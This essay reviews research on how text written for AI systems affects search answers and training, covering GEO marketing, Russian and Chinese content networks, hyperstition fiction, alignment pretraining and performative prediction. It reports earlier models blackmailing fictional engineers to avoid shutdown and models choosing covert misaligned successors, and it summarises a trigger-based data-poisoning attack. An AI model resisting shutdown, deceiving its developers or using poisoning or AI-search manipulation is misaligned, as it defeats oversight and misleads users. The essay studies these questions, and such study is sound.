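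Adding statistics did worse than CORE and produced false claims. All 80 of the resulting product descriptions contained figures that the specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". The instructions had allowed the language model to use hypothetical data.

Chen and Koudas studied how pages get found and cited by observing existing pages rather than running an experiment on them. They collected 158,099 answers over 90 days, most of them about home internet and the rest about business software. GEO consultants often advise clients to add a block of frequently asked questions. Pages about home internet with such a block had 18.1% more citations than pages without one, but this was because frequently cited websites use these blocks more often. Among pages on the same website, those with the block had 3.4% fewer citations, a difference that could easily be chance.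 *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) likewise found that pages of questions and answers had slightly less influence on AI answers than other pages.

A close match between a page and the questions people ask was more useful. Within a website, pages whose titles matched one standard deviation better had 14.1% more citations. But all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website, while its own search results explained 32%. Part of that gap is unavoidable because ChatGPT can cite only pages it has retrieved. Ranking high on Google doesn't ensure that ChatGPT will retrieve a page, as 97% of the pages it retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries.

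These studies give a hotel owner little reason to pay for a general promise of more AI visibility. She would probably do better to answer travellers' questions in plain words, which costs less and also helps the travellers.

### How much real writing has changed

Authors may change their pages to suit AI search engines whether or not the changes work. To estimate how common this is, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise generative engine optimisation (GEO) in *GEO-Flag*. They ran it on 10,095 pages that Google and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real search queries, and it flagged 8.9% of them. Among pages with a stated modification date, the share flagged rose from 7.0% for 2024 to 12.8% for 2025 and 16.4% for 2026.

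The rise could partly reflect the spread of AI-written text. In the laboratory, the program's false alarm rate was 10.8 percentage points higher for AI-written pages than for human-written ones. If the same held on the live web, the share of AI-written pages would have to grow by about 86 percentage points to explain the whole 9.3-point rise. Such growth is implausible, so some of the increase is probably real. The overall figure of 8.9% is less certain, because when most pages have had no GEO, even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms.

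The clearest evidence of people writing for AI search comes from China. For *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid a generative engine optimization (GEO) company to publish two articles about a fictitious firm. Starting from the accounts that published them, they traced a network of 1,985 accounts on three content platforms and attributed 466,357 promotional articles to it. The typical article is a ranked list that answers a shopper's question and puts the client first. Such lists made up 16% of the network's promotional articles on one of the platforms, Bilibili, in 2024 and 57% in 2025. The network's Bilibili accounts had a median of nine followers, so they can hardly have been writing for regular readers.

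Most of the growth came from new accounts. Among accounts active in both years, the median share of ranked lists rose only from 7% to 10%. In the terms of the bypass example, this is mainly a volume effect. A few paying clients are behind hundreds of accounts, so a program that counts posts would register them as many satisfied customers.

Tang and colleagues then asked nine AI assistants questions that the network had targeted. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. The share rises to 20% under a looser definition that also includes genuine coverage of the clients. In a second set of questions, answers named the network's client 52% of the time and a leading competitor 68%. These figures do not show how much the clients gained, because the assistants would have mentioned some of them anyway. Clients with more articles were no more likely to be mentioned, although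 with only 14 clients the study could have missed a moderate effect.

In March 2026, a Chinese television programme on consumer rights demonstrated that such campaigns can work by showing a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a product that did not exist. The network's articles changed in the following months. The share of its Bilibili promotions with a ranking in the title fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles with a shopper's question became more common. One campaign for a bicycle brand switched within days to articles that called such rankings misleading and then gave the brand's "real" position. The network may have made these changes to avoid detection or because its clients wanted something new.

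Companies may also be tempted to plant recommendations on Reddit, which received 13% of Gemini's citations in Chen and Koudas's home internet data. ChatGPT often retrieved Reddit threads too, but cited them much less than other pages at the same rank. Fake praise on Reddit may therefore affect the two systems' answers very differently. These findings don't measure how many Reddit posts come from companies, and there seems to be no good estimate of this for Wikipedia either.

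### Startups leave the door open

Companies that want mentions in AI answers have a reason to admit AI crawlers. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, sampled 600 startups from the directory of Y Combinator, an American investor in young companies, and got usable results for 569 websites on 7 October 2026. Only three sites refused an AI search crawler in robots.txt, while 18 refused a training crawler. Fifteen of those 18 admitted every AI search crawler in the study, which makes sense for a company that wants mentions without supplying training data.

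Most of the startups had expressed no preference, since 467 of the 569 either had no file or had one that named no AI crawler. They still differ greatly from news publishers. About 60% of the reputable news sites in the study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues refused at least one AI crawler. Mehri and colleagues run a company that sells measurements of AI visibility, so they benefit from interest in the subject, but they fixed their rules before reading the files and released the data. Their sample covers software and finance companies, whose websites exist mainly to attract customers.

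This adds to the selection effect of opt-outs. Developers who respect robots.txt lose much of the journalism from their data but keep almost all the marketing pages of companies like these.

### Propaganda for chatbots

Political groups can use the same methods as hotels. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, concluded that the network aims to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly. Others call this "LLM grooming".

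In early 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers, as Shumlianskyi (2025) reports in *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda*. NewsGuard chose the stories because the network had promoted them, so the 33% rate doesn't apply to all chatbot answers about Russia or Ukraine.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) proposed another explanation, based on data voids, which are subjects on which little reliable material exists. If a propagandist publishes ten pages about a battle that a thousand news articles have covered, his pages are about 1% of what a search could find. If he instead invents a scandal that only two other pages mention, his ten pages make up 83%. An AI search engine can end up citing him because it found almost nothing else.

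Researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda websites, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). In a passage quoted by Pulse-Z, the researchers explain that most of those references debunked the claims, and that they were concentrated in answers to questions on topics mainstream media had barely covered.

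The two studies used different questions and chatbots, so the gap between 33% and 5% is hard to interpret. Timing may matter too. One false story NewsGuard tested was that Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. In the later study, the question about this story produced no references to Pravda sites, according to the appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025). In a test described in the UTS article, ChatGPT and Copilot both called this story and one other false and linked to fact-checkers. Fact-checkers may have supplied the missing reliable coverage after the false stories became well known.

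A data void also doesn't rule out manipulation. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) writes that hostile states may deliberately target data voids, and Ridl, a website about Russian politics, considers the two studies compatible for similar reasons. The evidence suggests that flooding the web works poorly on well-covered subjects but can work on obscure ones. A short, accurate page about a new rumour may therefore be more useful for a newspaper or public agency to publish than another general warning about propaganda.

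### From AI answers to training data

Most of this evidence concerns what chatbots read while answering a question. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page has usually just found it, so the citation doesn't show that the model learned the story in training. But a page written for this month's answers can stay online for years, and training crawlers collect it too. GEO often produces fluent text with headings and figures, which a filter that judges form may well accept. Chu and colleagues found that 69% of the citations on pages they flagged led to sources that had little editorial accountability or that readers could not easily check.

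Developers can remove some of this material. The makers of TildeOpen, a multilingual language model, excluded websites under EU sanctions from its training data, including the Pravda network. This works best when the unwanted text is on known websites. The Chinese network is harder to remove because other sites copy its articles, and most of the assistants that Tang and colleagues tested reached those articles mainly through the copies.

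Promotional pages that survive the filters could influence later searches. Chen and Koudas turned off web search and asked ChatGPT's model for recommendations to find out which brands it could recommend without searching. With search on, the model included such a brand in its own queries in 67% of cases, compared with 11% for other brands. The pages it cited did not support 46% of its mentions of brands the user had not named. A model might therefore keep mentioning a brand it learned in training after the pages that promoted the brand have disappeared.

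Chen and Koudas offer this as a hypothesis, because well-known brands also differ from unknown ones in size and press coverage. Testing it would require following a brand through a campaign and the release of a new model trained on the results. A hotel owner who wants guests this summer has little reason to wait for a new model, so any effect on training is a by-product for her. Some other writers care mainly about training and hope to influence what future models value.

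## Do people write to shape what AI values, and does it work?

A few writers say openly that they publish with future models in mind. The economist Tyler Cowen made the case to newspaper readers in *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening* (2025). His main reason is influence. Cowen already used chatbots at least ten times as much as Google and expected others to do the same, so a writer who slightly changes a model's answers about a subject can reach everyone who asks about it. He also wants to be remembered. The public forgets almost all authors, but a writer's great-grandchildren could learn what she thought from a model trained on her work. Cowen advises writers who want to be remembered this way to cover many subjects and to include what upsets them and what they treasure.

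Cowen also recommends being nice to AI systems, because models trained on human writing may have learned to return favours. He calls this conjecture. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans* that a text influences a model according to how much of the training data it makes up and how well it fits the model's overall character. Being nice to AI systems changes neither, so there is good reason to doubt Cowen's conjecture.

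Cowen was drawing on Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on AI, according to The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*. Five months before the column, Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, had quoted Gwern's argument in *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* (2024). In *You Should Write More Online*, Gwern argues that people who stop publishing for fear of AI erase their values and preferences from future models. Early text may matter most, because later models may learn from text that today's models generate, which could pass on its influence. In an interview quoted by The American Scholar, Gwern compared writing to voting on what future AI will be like.

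Gwern also expects that a future system could reconstruct people from what they wrote, and suggests making use of this: "You can write for the persona you'd like to become". This is self-presentation of the kind Goffman observed in hotel staff, who showed diners a better version of the kitchen. Gwern's advice would produce different training data from Cowen's, because a writer who wants an improved copy of herself has a reason to leave out her pettiness and doubts, while Cowen's writer, who wants her descendants to know her, has a reason to be candid.

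### Scott Alexander's objections

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander doubts that writing for AI would achieve much. In *Writing For The AIs*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he asks whether writing a good argument for atheism would make future models more atheist. He expects post-training to outweigh the argument. He thinks religion is too sensitive for companies to leave to the training data, so they will train their models to be neutral about it. He also expects any other values they train in to affect what the models say about religion.

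Even if post-training did not settle the matter, one essay would barely affect a model that took a weighted average of everything people have written about religion over thousands of years. A sufficiently intelligent model that instead thought the question through for itself would soon get beyond anything in the essay. Writing would therefore work only if a good essay could sway the model despite millions of careless comments and thousands of journal articles, and the model could not yet reason better than the essay's author. Alexander sees no theory of how AI systems form their values that would give this result.

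The argument about averages is strongest for a subject like religion and weaker for one that few people write about. The argument about independent thought assumes that a system can reach the right values by reasoning. But a system has to start from some values, and a writer might hope to influence those. The essay in The American Scholar allows that this could happen with very simple moral questions that don't depend much on intelligence. It also quotes the alignment researcher Adam Scholl, who expects that human writing may influence advanced systems, but only by a "rather uninspiring" amount.

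Other critics raise practical objections. Goedecke expects that if writing could shape a model's character, AI companies would take over the process. *Don't write for LLMs, just record everything*, a reply to Gwern, argues that an AI system that seized power might not have trained on a very large share of human writing, especially if other AI systems had done most of the research leading up to it. It also argues that a small influence would probably not do much good, because human values are complicated. A system that shared one ten-thousandth of a writer's preferences would not bring about one ten-thousandth of the future she wants.

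Alexander is also uneasy about succeeding in shaping AI values. He separates the basic rules that let people live together, such as freedom and fairness, from the ways of life people build on them. An AI that consulted past writers' views would already need the basic rules, and he doesn't think he should impose his own way of life on people in the year 3000.

None of these writers estimates how many people follow the advice. The American Scholar describes them as few but influential in some circles. Their texts are probably a very small part of any training dataset, unless one of them publishes an enormous amount of text.

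### Moral display for people and for machines

A writer who hopes to improve a model's values has a reason to appear as moral as possible. People already do this for human audiences. *Moral Grandstanding* (2016), by the philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke, describes how people use moral talk to get others to recognise their moral qualities. A grandstander may believe everything she says, but she says it largely to be admired. Tosi and Warmke argue that this can push a debate towards extremes. One speaker condemns a politician's remark, the next demands his resignation and another wants him prosecuted, each trying to seem more concerned about justice than the last. Such speakers may express stronger views than they hold, which is a performance effect.

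Likes and shares encourage people to express moral outrage. William Brady, Killian McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021), used software to detect outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. When a person's outrage received twice as much feedback, they expressed about 2 to 3% more of it the next day they tweeted. The effect is small, but it can recur every day. Other causes, such as a scandal in the news, could raise both outrage and likes, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 240 participants in a simulated social network and controlled which posts received likes. Participants who got more likes for outrage learned to choose outraged posts more often.

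The claim that an AI audience adds to moral display is conjecture for now, because no published study seems to have tested it. The mechanism that Brady and colleagues found depends on quick, visible feedback, and a model that trains on a post gives none. People who knew they were training an AI did reject more unfair offers in the ultimatum game, but rejecting an offer meant giving up money in private, which is different from saying something admirable in public.

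Some people do write to shape AI values. For example, the forum post *A better hyperstition for AI readers* greets AI systems directly and sympathises with them over the "anti-AI xenophobia" in their training data. But it also addresses human readers, telling them which part they can skip. Almost every public page has both human and AI readers, so it is hard to tell for which audience an author is moralizing.

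An experiment could separate the effect of writing for an AI from the effect of writing for people. Researchers would ask people to write about the same moral question and randomly tell each person that the text would go to human readers, to an AI in training, to both or to nobody. If those writing for both moralized more than those writing only for people, that would suggest the AI audience increased the moralizing. Comparing the AI-only group with the group writing for nobody would show whether people moralize for an AI even when they expect no human to read the text. Raters would not know which group each text came from.

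On a real platform, researchers could look for changes that affect only one audience, either people or machines. If the platform hid its like counts, moralizing for people should decline, but moralizing for machines should not. If it credibly promised to stop using posts for training, the opposite should happen. Pages that crawlers collect but few people read may also give clues. Gwern, for example, publishes source code with extensive explanations partly so that models will learn from them. Companies also write such pages for AI search, so researchers would have to exclude promotional text.

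### Thousands of novels about friendly AI

Fiction is a clearer case of people deliberately writing for training data. Much science fiction is about machines that turn against people, and some researchers worry that models learn from it how an AI is expected to behave. They call this hyperstition, which Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* describes as a loop in which people write stories about AI, the stories become training data, and the training data shapes how AI behaves.

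In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Aaron Silverbook proposed using the same loop for good. He guessed that the web held about a billion words of fiction about AI and that the AI misbehaved in 70% of it, which left 300 million words about well-behaved AI. Since a language model could write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, he estimated that he could double that amount for about $7,000. Alexander gave him a $5,000 grant. According to the announcement quoted in *Here's an Idea for You* (2025), Alexander had once suggested writing a few thousand such books, though he thought at the time that he was joking.

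Silverbook released 5,000 AI-generated novels. He explains in *Silicon morality plays* that the novels retell existing plots because the language models were bad at inventing an overall story and knowing when to end it. In his version of *Huckleberry Finn*, the hero has a helpful AI companion who never turns evil.

Silverbook then tried a different approach with Geodesic Research, a group that studies how training data affects a model's values. His team generated 40,000 stories about a benevolent being whose name is a rare symbol. Since the symbol isn't associated with evil robots, a developer could train a model on the stories and then tell the model that it is one of these beings. In *Special Persona Training*, he reports mildly positive results but says he has become more pessimistic about using fiction to give a model good character. Dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always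 good seemed to work better than stories.

### Marking and withholding texts about misbehaviour

Other authors try to keep their writing out of training data because it describes AI misbehaviour. An essay on how a model might deceive its developers could help researchers, but a future model trained on it could also learn the methods it describes. An author can leave the essay unpublished, share it privately, or add a canary string, which is a unique code that lets a developer find the text and remove it. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes such a code to keep its answers out of training data, and some safety researchers have adopted the practice. There seems to be no count of the texts authors have marked or withheld.

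A canary string is a request, like robots.txt, and works only if developers act on it. *BIG-Bench Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong by the user Jozdien, reported that a version of GPT-4 could reproduce BIG-bench's canary string. The developers had therefore not removed every page containing the string from the training data. This doesn't prove that the model trained on the test answers, because other pages also quote the string.

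In May 2026, Anthropic said why it thought some of its earlier models had blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid a shutdown. It blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, which gave authors a new reason to worry about such texts. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* objects that the evidence is indirect. Anthropic had shown that training on better material reduced the behaviour, but this doesn't show what caused it. The models could also have learned blackmail from stories about humans, or the test may have seemed to invite it.

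The same critic warns that blaming such texts pressures people to stop discussing the dangers of AI and shifts responsibility from companies to their critics. That is a serious drawback, because the public loses the discussion even if the models don't improve. He would remove stories about psychotic machines from training data but keep reasoned essays on why an AI might seek power, since a very capable system could work out strategies for doing so without them. Developers can filter the data themselves, so the essays can stay online.

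### Testing whether text about AI changes a model

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hyperstition idea by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One version used ordinary web text, and another used the same text after software had removed most discussion of AI. Two more versions used ordinary text plus AI-generated documents, about 1% of the total. These documents described AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

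The researchers then put each model in the role of an AI and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. For example, the model could build a successor that followed its developers' goals, or one that secretly followed its own. Here is how often each version chose the misaligned action, meaning the one that went against what people wanted, before any post-training:

| Training data | Scenarios also covered by the added documents | New scenarios |
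|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and it worked on new scenarios too. Adding bad examples made little difference, and none on new scenarios. These results support writing good examples more than withholding bad ones. Tice and colleagues still see a case for filtering specific information, such as how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use that information to tell when it is being monitored.

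The large effect of good examples came under favourable conditions. The researchers generated an average of about 2,800 documents of each type for every scenario in the first column. The new scenarios came from a different source but covered similar dangers and had the same two-choice format. The researchers also trained each version only once. A model that picks the better answer in a quiz may act differently when it has a long task and real tools.

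Tice and colleagues added Silverbook's novels late in training and found them far less effective than the documents written for the scenarios. The stories about the benevolent being worked better than ordinary web text when the researchers told the model that it was such a being. But those models had also been trained on data with most discussion of AI removed, which could explain part of the improvement. Most of a novel is plot, scenery and other characters, while the successful documents described in detail what an AI did in a dangerous situation and why.

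The novels are also a tiny share of what large models read. Tice and colleagues counted 881 million tokens in 5,219 texts. Added to a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, like FineWeb, they would make up

$$\frac{881\ \text{million}}{15\ \text{trillion}} \approx 0.006\%.$$

Silverbook would need about 890,000 novels of the same length to reach the 1% in the experiment. He might need far fewer if the number of documents matters more than their share, but Tice and colleagues leave this question open. They did find that timing matters. Half a billion tokens of good examples in the last 1% of training lowered the rate of misaligned choices to 0.9%, a larger reduction than from ten times as many tokens spread throughout training. People who publish online can't choose when their writing is used in training, because the developer decides that.

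### A planted trigger is not a value

Some people have taken another experiment as evidence that a few documents are enough to influence a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on web text with a few planted documents. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. After training on 250 of them, models of every size produced gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and wrote normally otherwise. A hundred were not enough to have this effect. The largest models were affected even though they were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

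The attack works with so few documents because nothing else in the training data competes with them. Suppose that an author plants $k$ documents showing how to respond to some cue, and that $c$ other documents contain the same cue. Her share of what the model can learn about it is

$$\frac{k}{k+c}.$$

Nobody else uses the trigger phrase, so $c$ is zero and the attacker's share is 100% in a dataset of any size. If the author instead wants to change how a model responds to questions about honesty, and ten million other documents discuss honesty, 250 documents give her a share of 0.0025%. The formula doesn't explain why 100 documents failed, since their share was also 100%. Evidently, a new pattern also has to appear in the training data a minimum number of times.

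A trigger is also much simpler to learn than a value, because it links one phrase to one response, while a value has to affect a model's choices in many situations the author never described. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this behavior. The result is a reason to worry about sabotage, but it gives Gwern's writer little reason for hope unless hardly anyone else writes about her subject.

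### Beliefs learned from a few hundred replies

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to values. The researchers fine-tuned ten models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on short replies to everyday events such as a late bus. They trained each version of a model on about 343 replies, all written from one belief about oneself, such as being incapable or being lovable. The replies almost never named the belief.

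The researchers then tested the models on kinds of questions the training had not covered, such as how someone would cope with a problem or explain why it happened. Each question had six possible answers, one for each belief in the study. The models chose the answer that matched their training 31 to 41% of the time, up from 16.7% before training. The training also changed their behavior on unrelated tasks. Models trained on the belief of being incapable said "I don't know" to factual questions about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, even though both could answer them.

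So a model can pick up an attitude from text that never states it. If values work the same way, a model might learn something from a writer's tone even when it doesn't learn from her arguments. But Wu and colleagues studied beliefs about oneself rather than moral values, and their method gave the text unusual influence, because a few hundred replies used to fine-tune a finished model affect it far more than the same replies scattered through trillions of tokens of web text.

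Their other tests suggest that the effect would be even weaker on the web, where text comes from millions of people who disagree with one another. When they presented the sentences as another person's thoughts, the shift in one model fell from 22.0 to 16.5 points. The shift also became less specific when they replaced some of the replies with neutral ones, and less specific still when the replacements expressed a different belief.

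### How much survives post-training

Persona selection is one theory of how early training text could matter later. As *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises it, a model learns many characters during pretraining, and post-training selects one and refines it into the assistant people talk to. If this is right, a writer could influence which characters are available, but the developer would still choose among them, so Alexander's objection about post-training would be partly right.

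Some experiments support this. Tice and colleagues trained one model on good examples and another on ordinary web text. After ordinary post-training, and with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time and the second 34%. But a model given bad examples throughout training also chose misaligned actions less often after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that appeared in the model's earlier training. This is another reason to doubt that withholding texts about misbehaviour does much good.

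Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on documents about the company's written principles for Claude and on stories about a well-behaved AI (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). This cut behaviour such as blackmail to less than a third of its earlier rate in tests that the documents did not cover. Anthropic chose which documents to use and when, much as Goedecke predicted companies would.

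OpenAI's results in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* were less encouraging. Its researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini and added a stage of midtraining, which comes between pretraining and post-training. They used 230,000 of the documents by Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens, with good behaviour in one version and bad behaviour in another. Then they trained both versions to reason about mathematics and programming. A small difference remained on questions like those in the documents. On more realistic conversations, the two versions mostly scored alike. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, they did no better or worse on average than a model without the extra documents. The researchers left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how the documents and safety training would work together.

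Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how easily post-training can override earlier text. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. That is as much text as 146,000 posts like the nurse's. In the documents, AI systems followed a charter of fairness rules instead of choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice, so these examples did not show which one mattered. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

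When 164 of the post-training examples, or 2%, showed an AI breaking the charter to choose the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Those few examples outweighed a huge amount of earlier text. The reverse experiment had a weaker effect. In a model that had first read about maximising profit, 164 examples favouring the charter reduced profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%.

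Alexander's objection is therefore strongest where a company trains its model on the specific question a writer cares about, as it probably would with religion. Earlier text has more influence on questions that post-training leaves open. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. But the researchers gave the model a large, consistent set of documents late in training, which nobody can do by publishing on a blog.

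A writer would also find it hard to check whether she had succeeded, because a chatbot that repeats her moral views may not act on them. After training on the 164 examples, Baines and colleagues' model still explained the charter correctly, and its answers favored the charter's rules over profit about as often as before, but it now usually chose the cheapest crew.

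## What does this do to learning values from web text?

Few people can steer a model's values by writing for it, but developers who want models to learn values from the web have a wider problem. Value learning means inferring from human text or behaviour what people want or think is right, so that an AI system can act on it. It usually rests on the assumptions that text is a sample of what people think and that they wrote it independently of the system learning from it. Cen and colleagues call this independence "exogeneity" in their work on recommendation platforms.

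The exogeneity assumption fails when what someone writes, or whether she writes at all, depends on the model learning from her. It can hold even if she writes dishonestly. For example, she might exaggerate her generosity online, but do so just as much if no model were learning from her. A developer who knew her habit could then allow for it.

### A right answer by accident

Suppose 1,000 people are evenly split between two moral views, A and B. Those who hold A distrust AI companies, so each has only a 0.4 probability of staying in the data, compared with 0.8 for those who hold B. That leaves 200 people who hold A and 400 who hold B. If each of them writes one sincere post, A makes up 33% of the text, and a model trained on it would learn that A is a minority view.

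Now suppose a quarter of the remaining B-holders write as if they held A, perhaps because they think A will look better to future readers. This moves 100 posts from B to A, so A's share becomes 300 out of 600, or 50%. The figure is right again, but only because the two distortions happen to cancel out.

In general, let $p$ be the true share of A-holders, $s_A$ and $s_B$ the probabilities that holders of each view stay, and $m$ the fraction of remaining B-holders who write as if they held A. The share of text in favour of A is

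$$\frac{p\,s_A + (1-p)\,s_B\,m}{p\,s_A + (1-p)\,s_B}.$$

A developer sees the result but none of the four numbers behind it, and very different populations can produce the same 50%:

| People who hold A | A-holders who stay | B-holders who stay | Remaining B-holders who write as A | Text in favour of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% | 25% | 50% |
| 67% | 40% | 80% | 0% | 50% |
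| 33% | 80% | 80% | 25% | 50% |

Collecting more text from the same people doesn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same mixture.

Even when the total is correct, the posts behind it can be misleading. In the second row of the table, a third of the posts in favour of A come from people who don't hold it, and they may give reasons that no A-holder would accept. The total is also correct only because the two distortions cancel out. If A-holders went back to posting as often as B-holders while the pretence continued, A's share would rise to 62.5%.

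The example so far assumes that everyone writes one post, but a small group can publish far more than its share, as the Chinese promotional network did. Ten committed B-holders with a language model could write more than everyone else combined, varying the wording enough to get past a near-duplicate filter. B would then appear far ahead even if nobody had left or pretended.

Web text can misrepresent the share of people who hold a view, and how much this matters depends on what the model is for. A model that only has to represent both views can learn them from a lopsided sample, as long as neither view disappears. Getting the share right matters more if the model acts on the majority view, or defaults to it when a user asks what is right without saying by whose standards.

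### When the model changes the text it learns from

The example treats the learner as fixed, but developers release a model, people react to it, and the next model trains on text that includes their reactions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a mathematical framework for such loops. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the term to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that performs an action, such as making a promise. A performative prediction changes the thing it predicts. For instance, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default.

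Machine learning normally assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that arises once that model is in use. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

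Here $Z$ is a piece of data and $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model fits it. Each new model is the best fit to the data that the previous one brought about. A model is a stable point if it is the best fit to the data that it brings about itself:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

Retraining a stable model gives the same model again, so its developer sees no reason to change it.

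Some loops have no stable point. In one example from the paper, the outcome is always 0 if the model predicts one half or more, and always 1 if it predicts less. Similarly, if everyone on a forum argued against whichever side a chatbot favoured, a chatbot retrained on their posts would switch sides, the members would switch too, and the cycle would keep repeating.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a unique stable point if

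$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount, $\gamma$ describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best fit, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so if this is 0.5, the distance at least halves every time. Retraining therefore settles when people react only mildly to changes in the model, but can fail to settle if they react more strongly.

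A large language model's loss lacks the regular shape the theorem requires, so a developer can't use the theorem to predict whether a chatbot's loop will settle. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its internal numbers. That fits chatbots better, since people react to a chatbot's answers and never see those numbers.

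A model that reaches a stable point can also be wrong about what people thought before it existed. Another example in *Performative Prediction* can be read as a question about opinions. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another approve of something, and that publishing a prediction for a group shifts its approval in the predicted direction by a quarter of the prediction's distance from 50%. The stable model predicts 63.3% approval in the first group. This exactly matches the group's approval after the prediction is published, but overstates its original distance from 50% by a third.

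The stable model is the best fit to the data its predictions produce, but another model can have a smaller error on the data that its own predictions produce. In this example, that other model predicts 70% approval for the first group. Only 65% of the group then approve, but the more extreme prediction moves the two groups' approval rates further apart, which makes their members easier to predict. A developer who wanted to know what people thought without the model would need the original 60%, which neither model gives.

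In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can account for the reaction and still come true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to find such predictions efficiently. It also proves that they can be useless, because they can match outcomes on average in every group and still explain none of the variation between people. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining settles on the model with the largest error.

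Hardt (2026) reaches a more hopeful result in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. He assumes that at least a small part of the data doesn't depend on the model, such as the real quality of a video that a platform recommends. Even if 90% of clicks reflect how prominently the platform displays a video and only 10% reflect its quality, suitably adjusted retraining eventually ranks videos by quality, though it doesn't recover how much they differ.

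Hardt applies the same idea to language models that train partly on their own output. In the example of A and B, let $x_t$ be A's share according to the current model, $\lambda$ the fraction of new text that repeats the model's mixture of views, and $s$ A's share in the rest of the text. Then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,s + \lambda\,x_t.$$

The model's distance from $s$ shrinks by the factor $\lambda$ each round, so its early mistakes fade even when most new text copies it. But $s$ may not be the truth. If A-holders have withdrawn, $s$ is 33%. When half of new text repeats the model, a model that starts at the correct 50% moves to 41.7%, 37.5% and 35.4% over the next three rounds, and eventually settles at 33%.

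This limits how useful Hardt's result is for value learning. Retraining can gradually reduce the influence of a particular model, but not a distortion that stays the same whichever model is in use. For example, people who withdrew because they object to AI training in general won't come back when a company releases a better chatbot.

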